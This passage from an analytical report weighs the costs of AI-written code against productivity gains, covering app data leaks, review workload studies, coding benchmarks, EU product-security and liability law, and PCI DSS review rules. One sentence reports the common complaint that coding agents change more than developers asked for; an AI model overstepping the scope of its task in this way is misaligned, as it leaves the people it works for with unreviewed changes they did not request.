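It is even less clear whether AI-written code was at fault in the case of Grok Build, another tool for making apps. More than 35,000 of its apps were open to visitors without a login, and many contained customer data. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* attributes this to the way users shared the apps, so the code itself may have been fine. The Israeli security company RedAccess found a similar problem across several app-building and hosting services, where about 5,000 of some 380,000 publicly accessible files and apps contained sensitive company information.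 Its chief executive said the apps were public by default, wiwi reports.

In weighing these leaks against AI's productivity gains, whether they would have happened without AI matters more than whether the code or the settings were at fault. Many of these apps would probably not exist if their makers had needed to write the code themselves or pay someone to do it. If so, the leaks are an added cost of AI tools even if the code was correct, and the apps' value is an added gain.

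### How attackers' use of AI could raise the stakes

The probability in the expected-loss formula depends partly on how much time and money an attack takes. If breaking into the shop takes a skilled criminal two days, its list of orders may not be worth the trouble. If an AI agent can do it overnight for a few dollars, the same flaw becomes worth exploiting. Small, obscure sites would lose the most protection, and many vibe-coded apps are small and obscure. Zhao adds that because millions of developers use the same models, the same mistake may appear in many projects, so an attacker who finds it once can search for it everywhere. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

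Attackers seem to be getting faster. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026, as The Decoder reports. A firm that takes 100 days to install a patch would now finish after the first attack in more than half of these cases, up from less than half. For about 23% of the exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of disclosure, when many users could not yet have installed a fix. VulnCheck's figures don't show that AI caused the change. The news site CyberScoop describes AI's contribution to exploited flaws in that period as muted, but says this may change because the AI companies' main programmes for finding vulnerabilities only started in April and May.

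Warnings have become slower. GitHub sends automatic alerts about vulnerable packages only after reviewing an advisory, and its reviewers began falling behind in May 2026. For advisories that projects had published on GitHub themselves, Segal and colleagues found that the median wait for review rose from about ten hours between July 2022 and August 2025 to six days in a later group drawn mostly from 2026.

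A flaw can be expensive even if nobody exploits it. Microsoft's security update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set in June, CyberScoop reports. Firms that use the affected products have to test and install the fixes. The simple expected-loss formula leaves out such costs, so a firm should add the cost of responding to serious flaws that nobody exploits. If attackers can move faster, more flaws will need an urgent response. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, which may reduce successful attacks but also creates more urgent patches.

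### Who pays

The people whose passport scans leaked from Lovable apps had not saved any programming time themselves, and the makers of the apps may never have to compensate them for their losses.

Return to the shop, with its 2% chance of an attack and its own possible cost of $300,000. Assume that AI saved it $10,000 of working time and also introduced the flaw, and that an attack would cost its customers another $700,000 in fraud and wasted time:

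| | Shop | Customers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss | $6,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| **Net result** | **+$4,000** | **−$14,000** | **−$10,000** |

The offset is 60% for the shop and 200% for everyone together. A manager who considers only the shop's profits would be right to keep using AI. If attackers' own AI tools doubled the probability to 4%, the shop's expected loss would rise to $12,000, and AI would no longer be profitable even for the shop. The table leaves out any benefit to customers, whose net loss would be smaller if the shop passed on some of the saving through lower prices or better service.

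The gap between private and total costs can be widest for the smallest developers. Liability law helps customers only if whoever released the code can pay, and a founder with $20,000 in the bank can't compensate them for $700,000 of harm. If the business is a limited company, he can usually close it and leave most of the loss with them, so he has less reason to pay for a security review than a large firm with assets to lose.

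## What it costs to review, repair and maintain AI-written code

A firm that pays for a security review mostly pays for people's time. At the online shop, an agent writes the order page and opens a pull request. A second developer reads the change, works out what it should do and looks for mistakes. A scanner produces three warnings within minutes, and somebody has to decide which are real. One concerns the SQL injection flaw. The other two are false alarms, including one about a test file that customers never reach. Ruling out a false alarm can take longer than confirming a real flaw, because the developer has to trace every route an attacker might take to the code.

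The repair itself takes one line. The developer then adds a test that tries the attack, runs all the tests again and asks the reviewer for a second look. Here is how the time might add up, in minutes, using invented figures:

| Step | Hand-written page | AI-written page |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 240 | 120 |
| Human review | 45 | 75 |
| Sorting the scanner's warnings | 20 | 30 |
| Repair | 15 | 25 |
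| Retest and second review | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | **340** | **280** |

AI saves 120 minutes of writing but adds 60 minutes of other work, which offsets 50% of the saving by the day of release. If the AI-written page then needs ten minutes more upkeep a month than the hand-written one, the remaining hour is gone after six months. If both need the same upkeep, the shop still saves an hour overall. Ease of maintenance can therefore matter more than the length of the first review.

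### Why reading code can take longer than writing it

A reviewer has to work out why each line of the order page is there, which a developer who wrote it by hand would already know. Suppose the page lets a visitor try five confirmation codes a minute. A developer who set that limit could explain that the support team asked for it. If an agent chose it, the developer who submitted the page may not know whether the number matters, and the reviewer has to ask the product manager or guess.

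The difference is greatest for short changes with wide effects. Changing one line in a rule about who may see which orders takes a minute, but checking it means finding every page that relies on the rule. Someone changing the line by hand would probably have done much of that work first. Some of the extra review therefore isn't an extra cost for the firm, because it replaces work the author would have done.

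Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory of such effects from what developers write in blogs and on Reddit. They used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. In their theory, reviews are slower and less effective when the intent behind the code is missing. Clean, professional-looking code makes reviews faster, because reviewers relax and approve it too soon. The theory predicts that sceptics will review AI-written code slowly and everybody else will review it quickly and poorly, so average review time could stay the same while quality falls. The paper presents the theory as a set of hypotheses to test, and its sources are opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools.

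### Security thinking moves from writing to review

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a coding task with an AI agent. The engineers could choose to build a page for updating user profiles, set up a new project or fix a fault in file uploads. The instructions didn't mention security.

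None of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt either, although they had just been discussing it. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the agent's profile page took the user's ID from the request itself, so anyone could edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained and learned about attacks that overload a server, which he hadn't considered. Years of experience didn't predict who would catch a problem.

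Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools lead engineers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. The interviews support this, and one engineer admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools." The coding sessions are weaker evidence because nobody did the tasks without AI, and engineers also forget about security when they write code by hand. Another participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same output in his real job. If the conclusion is right, reviewers have to supply requirements that nobody wrote down, which is slower than checking code against a list. This needn't always take long, since one of the two engineers who succeeded needed to ask only one question.

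### How a review queue grows

Suppose the shop's reviewer can check ten changes a day on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the average time from submission to finished review is:

> **Time to finished review (in days)** = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can check per day − changes arriving per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to finished review |
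|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 11 | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a day, the delay quadruples. A modest rise in output can therefore sharply slow a team whose reviewers were busy before it adopted AI.

Delay and labour are different costs. At 9.5 changes a day the reviewer works only 19% more than at 8, and a change waiting in a queue takes nobody's time. The delay adds labour if the rest of the code is updated in the meantime and the author has to rework the change, or if the author has forgotten the details by the time the reviewer asks questions. The shop also loses money if customers wait longer for a useful feature, and an offset calculated only in working hours would leave out that loss.

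When a review backlog grows, most teams eventually hire reviewers, submit less code or check it less carefully. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, a heavier load leads to shallower reviews. The firm would then record no increase in review time, but would have more incidents later.

Public GitHub data partly support the idea that people check agents' work less. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster than human ones and draw less discussion. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable share for human pull requests was 21.5%. But the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human level of about 14% by early 2026. The developer who started the agent could reasonably count as either a reviewer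 or the author, and that choice determines whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code.

In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, reviews took longer and drew more comments. A company can require a second person to approve every change, whereas the owner of a small public project can merge changes without review. Companies therefore probably spend more on review labour than such projects do, but face less risk from unchecked code.

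### What surveys and company records show

For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July of that year. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, a reversal of DORA's 2024 result, but also with higher instability. Throughput covers how often a team releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach users and how fast the team recovers from a failed release. Instability combines the share of releases that need an immediate fix or reversal (the change failure rate) with the share made only because something broke.

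Both parts of instability are shares of releases, so if a team releases more and its instability rises, its failures have grown faster than its output. The critics' argument that repair costs could catch up with the productivity gains depends on this pattern, although most failed releases have nothing to do with security.

The survey can show that AI use and instability occur together across many organisations, but not that one causes the other, even though DORA writes that AI "increases" instability. A team under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI and break things more often. Respondents also reported both their AI use and their team's performance, so those with a low opinion of AI might remember more failures. The improvements DORA found were modest. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement." At the time of the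 survey, DORA was part of Google Cloud, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the instability. DORA doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition of the survey, so these answers describe the tools of mid-2025.

Records from development tools don't depend on memory, but the companies that publish them usually sell something related. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies, says faster coding is not turning into faster delivery. It also says the heaviest users' AI bills now rival the cost of hiring someone, which would make tool costs a large part of what offsets those users' productivity gains. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its customers include firms worried about these problems.

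InfoQ reports that a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software, found that only 28% of developers had noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If so, counting only developers' hours leaves out some of the firm's most expensive staff time.

Spotify, where monthly changes more than doubled, reworked its testing, monitoring, automated maintenance and ability to reverse bad releases, according to InfoQ. It had to spend on these controls to handle the extra output, but it can spread that cost over more than twice as many changes.

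### How much AI-written code is fit to merge

Every change that a reviewer sends back needs more work. Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, they judge a solution on its correctness, the quality of its tests, its style and whether it stays within the task's scope. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as blocking scores zero.

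Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results in October 2026 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, scored 49.1% in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These scores differ from merge rates because a solution that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points on the others. The share of solutions that pass every blocking criterion is therefore at least as high as the score. Fable 5.2 met the maintainers' minimum standard in at least 49% of attempts, and possibly in many more. The tasks are also large, and their prompts are deliberately incomplete.

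Human developers might not do much better by this standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle problems in the merged code. During one check, an agent found a security vulnerability in the code a project had merged. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in how models rank, but it has less reason to make them all look bad.

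The benchmark also tests for a type of mistake that takes a lot of work to catch. The agent fixes the bug described in the prompt but misses the same bug in a similar part of the code that the prompt doesn't mention. At the shop, an agent might repair the SQL injection flaw on the order page and leave an identical one on the returns page. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will miss the second flaw, because it is in a file the agent never touched.

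### Maintenance in projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The study dated adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and compared each project's change over time with the change in 1,380 similar projects that never added one.

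Lines of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, and commits by 55.4%. After two months, neither gain was still statistically significant. The side effects lasted longer:

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Duplicated code | +7.0% | No |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
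| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Complexity here is a score for how hard the code is to follow, for instance because it nests many conditions inside each other.

The lasting burden explains only part of the speed the projects lost after their brief gain, according to estimates by He and colleagues, though the pattern looks like what the offset argument predicts. Their model implies that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 39%. (They put it at 64.5%, which seems to measure the loss against the reduced output instead of the original.) The 41.6% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%. Complexity would have to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%, to cancel the whole gain from Cursor.

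He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor settings. That fits the explanation, although people also tend to edit settings when they are busy with the project anyway.

Most of the extra warnings came with the extra code. After adjusting for the size of the code base, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was only about 9% higher. A firm whose additional code is useful may find the extra maintenance worthwhile. The warnings cover reliability and maintainability as well as security.

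The results may not apply to a typical company in late 2026. The median project had three contributors, who could drop a tool at any time, and the agents were much weaker than today's. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers already used.

### An experiment on extending other people's code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested maintenance more directly, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned those solutions to new developers, who extended them without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, these developers should have taken longer to extend it than code written without AI.

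Developers who extended code written with an AI assistant did not differ significantly from those who extended code written without one, either in completion time or in the quality of the extended code. Code from people who used AI habitually may even have led to slightly better results. In the first phase, developers with an assistant had finished in 30.7% less time at the median, so in this experiment the time saved in writing the code did not lead to a measurable loss for the next developer.

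This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that AI-written code is generally hard to maintain, and critics seldom mention it. But it covers only one extension of one application, and a small difference could have gone undetected. It took place in late 2024, before agents were common, so a person had guided the writing of most of the code. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells the quality measure the study uses, although completion time doesn't depend on that measure.

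The two studies can both be right. A developer who adds one feature with an assistant may leave readable code, while a project that takes in several times its usual amount of code for a month or two becomes harder to understand as a whole. A firm can partly control which of these happens by limiting how much code it merges before someone has tidied it up.

### One-off costs and lasting costs

Some of this work ends once developers have learned which tasks suit an agent and the firm has written review rules, set up scanners and added missing tests. DORA's May 2026 report on the returns from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). The Cursor projects had the opposite pattern, with a burst of output followed by a decline. A volunteer can start generating features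 on the first day, while a company may have to train people and change its procedures first. In both cases, output in the first three months is a poor guide to later output.

Other costs return with every change or every month, including the reading, the false alarms, the repairs, the upkeep of a larger code base and the price of the tools. A firm should spread the one-off costs over the years it expects to benefit and subtract the lasting ones in full. Suppose the shop spends 120 hours on training and new tests, and AI then saves it 100 hours of writing a month:

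| Lasting extra work per month | Monthly net gain | Time to recover the 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 60 hours | 2 months |
| 80 hours | 20 hours | 6 months |
| 105 hours | −5 hours | Never |

A study that covers only the first two months would show no net gain in the first row and a loss of 80 hours in the second, even though AI eventually saves time in both.

Review is the hardest of these costs to classify. It may get cheaper as reviewers learn an agent's habits and the firm reserves close human review for risky changes, such as those to logins and payments. Many of the developers whose opinions Agarwal and colleagues collected expect the opposite, arguing that people who skim agents' code never learn how the system works, so they review the next change more slowly and less well. No study has yet followed the same reviewers long enough to show whether review gets cheaper or more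 expensive.

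## What product-security and liability law requires

European product-security law sets the same requirements for AI-written code as for hand-written code. The main law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A founder who markets an app written by AI is therefore its manufacturer, just as if he had hired a programmer to write it. The Act's article on AI covers products that are themselves high-risk AI systems, not products written with the help of AI tools. *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?*, from Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, interprets the Act the same way.

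Even when the law imposes the same duties on AI-written and human-written code, meeting them can cost a firm more when AI writes the code, because the firm may release more of it or may struggle to account for code that none of its developers wrote.

### Which software the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to connected hardware and to commercial software that people run on their own devices. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on interpreting the Act isn't binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, which quotes the guidance at length, software that users only access over the internet is not a product under the Act, and neither is a website.

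The shop's order page is therefore outside the Act as long as customers open it in a browser. Suppose the shop also publishes a free phone app with the same order lookup. If the shop uses the app to make money, the app is a product, and the part of the shop's server that the app needs to work is part of that product. The SQL injection flaw on that server would then be a flaw in the product.

This boundary leaves out a lot of AI-written code. The Act probably wouldn't cover a social network that people use through a browser, as Moltbook's human visitors did, or a dashboard that a firm builds for its own staff. Other laws may still apply, including data protection law and a separate EU directive on the security of larger cloud providers. Some cases are less clear, such as systems for distributing updates. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, treats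 a manufacturer's update system as part of the product, but *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists systems for distributing security updates among those that don't count.

Prototypes are also exempt. A firm can show an insecure mock-up at a trade fair or demonstration if a visible sign says it doesn't comply, and it can release unfinished software for a limited test period. The exemption ends if the firm offers the mock-up as a finished product.

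The Act's main rules don't cover open-source software unless somebody makes money from it. A developer who uses an agent to write a pull request for someone else's open-source project takes on no duties under the Act. But a firm that builds the project into a commercial product has to check that it's safe to use. So if agents make open-source code worse, some of the cost will fall on firms that never used an agent.

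### What manufacturers will have to do

Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which describes how people will use the product, what could go wrong and which security measures will deal with it. The assessment has to inform the design, so the manufacturer can't leave it until the code is finished.

According to SCHUTZWERK, the guidance says that cost and a firm's own tolerance for risk aren't enough to show that it has dealt with a risk adequately. A firm therefore can't accept a risk just because removing it would cost more than the firm itself expects to lose. Suppose it would cost $10,000 to remove the flaw from the earlier example, which had an expected loss of $6,000 for the shop and $14,000 for its customers. A shop that cared only about its profits would leave the flaw in. The law makes the shop remove it, which costs the shop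 $4,000 more than it saves but leaves the shop and its customers together $10,000 better off.

The manufacturer also has to check components from outside suppliers, including open-source packages. It might check whether a package gets regular security updates, search public databases for known flaws, or run its own tests. It records the components in a software bill of materials, a formal list of what the product contains and where each part came from. If an AI agent adds five packages instead of writing the code itself, the manufacturer has five more components to check.

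Before release, the firm writes technical documentation and assesses whether the product meets the requirements. The firm can assess ordinary products itself, according to the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026. Some security products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. The firm then signs a declaration that the product complies and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. It must keep the paperwork for at least ten years.

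A firm that follows an officially listed technical standard can presume that its product complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. As of July 2026, the EU hadn't listed any standards for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Until it does, each firm has to show for itself that its product complies.

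After release, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates for as long as it expects people to use the product, which usually means at least five years. It must also keep testing the product. Orrick reports that the manufacturer can't just repeat the same tests at intervals, but must also review whether new threats require new ones.

Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider a firm's size, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a small developer would pay.

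None of this bans vibe coding. But another law firm, Bristows, argues in *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* that a product is unlikely to comply if nobody has thought about its design, checked its packages or reviewed its code. Bristows sees no conflict with the Act when developers use the same tools under normal supervision, and thinks a second review, by a person or a machine, may improve security.

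As with review, the paperwork may take longer for AI-written code, because somebody has to work out why an agent made its choices before documenting the reasons.

### When a change makes a new product

The Act requires a fresh assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects whether the product meets the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the firm assessed it. The modified version then counts as a new product. A firm that doubles its releases therefore does not necessarily double its assessment work.

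Under the guidance, the test for a substantial modification is whether an update opens new routes for an attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes how likely or harmful a known attack would be. SCHUTZWERK explains that neither the amount of code nor the version number decides this. A ten-line change could therefore be a substantial modification, while an agent's 5,000-line rewrite might not be.

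| Change to an app | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A patch that closes an SQL injection flaw | No |
| A new language or new icons | Generally not |
| Group chat that the original risk assessment already covered | No |
| A "remember me" login whose risks nobody had assessed | Yes |
| A monitoring tool that gains the power to control machines | Yes, if the original assessment didn't cover it |

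The chat, login and monitoring examples come from the March draft, and the patch example comes from CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*. The Act's preamble mentions a new input element as a possible case, because the manufacturer must then ensure that the app handles the input safely. Adding an order lookup to the shop's app could therefore qualify.

A firm can avoid some reassessments by planning ahead, since features it foresaw and assessed at the start generally don't require one. This favours firms that use agents to build what they had already planned. It helps much less when developers add features because an agent makes them easy to build, or when the agent changes more than they asked for, a common complaint according to Bristows.

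The final guidance also eased concerns about security fixes. Lewis Silkin quotes a passage saying that a security update isn't substantial if it adds no new risk and doesn't change the product's purpose, even when it involves major technical changes. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomed the revisions for reducing the risk that routine fixes would create disproportionate work. The Coalition, an industry group, had lobbied for such changes.

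When a modification is substantial, the firm can reuse its tests and documents for the parts that haven't changed. But even a minor update takes some work, because the firm can't know it is harmless without checking. SCHUTZWERK recommends a short security review before each release, covering new connections, permissions and packages. It sells help with such reviews, but the Act itself requires firms to keep their risk assessments and documentation up to date, whether or not an update is substantial.

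The Act lets a firm fix flaws in only the latest version of its software, provided that users of older versions can upgrade free of charge and without extra costs such as new hardware. Without this rule, supporting old versions could cost much more. A firm that released one substantially modified version a month and had to fix flaws in each for five years would end up maintaining 60 versions at once, or 120 if AI doubled its pace. Most phone apps could probably meet the upgrade condition, but software for factory machines might not, so faster releases could be much more expensive for its makers.

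Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the requirements unless their makers substantially modify them after that date. The March draft guidance would have required the whole product to comply after such a change, but according to Orrick, the final guidance doesn't. A firm that uses AI to add features faster may lose the exemption sooner, but it should have less old code to bring up to standard than under the draft.

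### Reporting an exploited flaw

One part of the Act, the reporting duty, has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the firm's update system. The duty covers products already on the market when it took effect and continues after the support period ends.

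Suppose an attacker uses the SQL injection flaw to download orders through the server behind the shop's app:

| Time | What happens | What the shop must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A customer complains that a stranger has her order details | Investigate without delay |
| Monday, 15:00 | Server records show that an attacker used the flaw | The reporting clock starts |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The 24-hour deadline | Send an early warning |
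| Wednesday, 12:00 | The shop fixes the server | The 14 days for the final report start |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The 72-hour deadline | Describe the flaw, the attack and any measures that the shop or its users can take |
| Wednesday, two weeks after the fix | The final deadline | Report the severity, the impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker |

The reporting deadline runs from when an initial assessment makes the shop reasonably certain that somebody has exploited the flaw in its product, not from when the complaint arrives. The shop should record that time itself, because the reporting platform doesn't, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

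The shop sends its reports through a single platform, which passes them to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. Since the orders contain personal data, it may have to file a separate report under data protection law.

Most of the work in this example is investigating the attack and repairing the server, which the shop would have to do even without the Act. The Act adds forms, notices and a deadline. Authorities can't fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline, but those firms still have to report.

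Many flaws never trigger the reporting duty. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw before any attacker does, the firm has to fix it but doesn't have to report it. A CVE in one of the app's packages triggers the duty only if somebody is exploiting the flaw in the app itself. If AI added 20 flaws to a product and each had a 0.5% chance of exploitation in a year, the firm would expect one extra report every ten years. Reporting is therefore unlikely to cancel much of the productivity gain unless attackers become far more active.

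### Liability when software causes harm

Fines go to the state, so they don't compensate the people a flaw has harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives some of them a claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there may have to rely on the older rules in the meantime.

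The directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it covers more than the Cyber Resilience Act. The blog KI-Codex explains that the directive covers software a machine can run, but in principle not source code on its own, which counts as information. The directive also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Liability doesn't depend on fault, so a firm that reviewed every line of an agent's code can still be liable. An injured person only has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A firm with good records will find it easier to defend itself than one that can't explain its own code.

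Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. This defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or arose because the manufacturer didn't provide a necessary security update. So each release that an AI agent helps write can create new liability.

The directive, however, covers only death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. In the earlier example, an attack on the shop cost its customers $700,000 in fraud and wasted time. They probably couldn't recover most of that under the directive, though data protection law might give them a separate claim. The directive would apply if the attacker had deleted their family photos.

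For most ordinary business software, the directive therefore moves only part of the cost of flaws from customers to firms. It matters much more for software that controls cars, medical devices or machinery, where a flaw can injure someone.

### US rules for federal suppliers

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The closest rules covered companies that sell software to the federal government. Under White House memos from 2022 and 2023, agencies had to obtain a form in which the supplier attested that it followed certain secure development practices. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew those memos and left each agency to decide what assurances it needs. Agencies can still ask for the form or for a software bill of materials.

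The form covered how a supplier developed its software, not how much code it wrote or whether AI wrote it. A supplier had to set up the practices once and then keep following them, so only part of the cost grew with its output. The costs now depend more on individual contracts, and a supplier to several agencies may have to answer different sets of questions.

### Which legal costs grow with AI

The duties in the Cyber Resilience Act differ in what makes them grow:

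| What drives the cost | Duties |
|---|---|
| Having a product on the market | First risk assessment, contact point for users, policy for handling reports of flaws, user instructions, record keeping |
| Releases and components | Updates to the risk assessment and documentation, checks on packages, bill of materials, reassessment after a substantial modification |
| Flaws | Repairs, security updates, notices to users and component makers, reports of exploited flaws, recalls |

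Some duties belong in more than one row. Regular testing, for example, is necessary even if the product never changes, but a product with more features needs more tests.

Here is how the yearly hours might change if a firm doubled its releases, using invented figures:

| Work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duties | 200 | 200 |
| Security check, 2 hours per release | 100 (50 releases) | 200 (100 releases) |
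| Reassessment, 15 hours per substantial modification | 75 (5 modifications) | 150 (10 modifications) |
| Reporting, 40 hours per exploited flaw | 4 (one every ten years) | 8 (one every five years) |
| **Total** | **379** | **558** |

Doubling its releases increases the firm's legal work by 47%. If AI saves the firm 100 hours a month, or 1,200 a year, the additional 179 hours of legal work offset about 15% of the gain. The firm could reduce the additional work by putting more changes into each release, although each check would then take longer. The table leaves out repairs because they are counted under maintenance costs.

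The fixed duties matter more when AI leads somebody to release a product that wouldn't otherwise exist. A founder who couldn't have written an app by hand had no such duties before. If he vibe-codes one and sells it in the EU, the 200 hours are all new work for him, and may be more time than he spent building the app. The Act could therefore cancel the gain for a solo developer with few customers while barely affecting a company that already has a compliance department.

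The Commission's official estimates don't show how large these costs are. When it proposed the Act in September 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion in total, or roughly 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It expected the Act to reduce the cost of security incidents for businesses by €180–290 billion a year. These figures predate coding agents and cover all products, whoever wrote the code, so firms would incur most of the €29 billion even if nobody used AI. They also don't show how much the cost of compliance rises when a firm doubles its releases.

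## Audits, safety certification and ownership of the code

The shop's order page is safe from SQL injection once it sends the customer's confirmation code to the database separately from the SQL command. But an auditor six months later will also want to know who reviewed that change, who approved its release and when. Without a record of this, the shop can fail the audit even though the code is secure. A page with complete records can also contain a flaw that its reviewer missed.

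A coding agent can leave a complete log of what it did, but the log isn't evidence that a competent person checked the result. The cost of producing that evidence depends mainly on the industry.

### Payment cards

PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment card data, and card companies enforce it through contracts. It covers the order page if that page could affect the systems that handle cards, though a small shop that sends customers to a payment provider's own page avoids most of the requirements. The standard doesn't mention AI-written code, but its rules for custom software apply however a firm produced the code, as the software vendor CloudApper points out.

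The shop has to review its custom code for vulnerabilities before release. If people do the reviewing, requirement 6.2.3.1, as reproduced by WithPCI, also requires that someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding and code review, examine each change and that management approve it. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*. A manual review therefore takes three people, even for a small change. The assessor later examines evidence of the changes to verify that the reviews took place.

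These rules don't settle who the author is when an agent writes the code. Suppose a developer asks an agent for the order page and reads the result carefully. He can count as the independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but if he is the author, a second developer has to read the page too. The shop would be wise to treat him as the author, because the rule is meant to bring in someone with a fresh view of the code, and he will share any misunderstanding in his prompt. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public projects the developer who started the agent is often the only person who examines the change, so many of these projects would fail the rule on that reading.

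A founder who works alone also cannot use manual review. He could use automated review, which SecurityMetrics, a firm that does PCI work, lists as an acceptable alternative in *Code Reviews*. An assessor might still question whether one language model's approval of another's code is enough.

PCI DSS doesn't require the shop to certify the AI tool that writes its code. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) lets those who assess compliance use AI but doesn't allow an AI system to be the assessor. The payment software project jPOS complains that this guidance doesn't help firms that run AI agents inside their own payment systems. The Council has also published *AI Principles* for such systems, but they are only guidance.

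Every change needs review and approval, and an agent that writes code faster doesn't shorten either, so that work grows with the number of changes. The yearly assessment should grow more slowly, because an assessor normally checks a sample of changes.

### Medical devices

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 vs FDA CSA* (2025) explains that the software's safety class determines how much work the standard requires. A failure in class A software can't injure anyone, in class B it could cause a minor injury, and in class C it could kill or seriously injure someone. The software that controls an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, would normally be class C.

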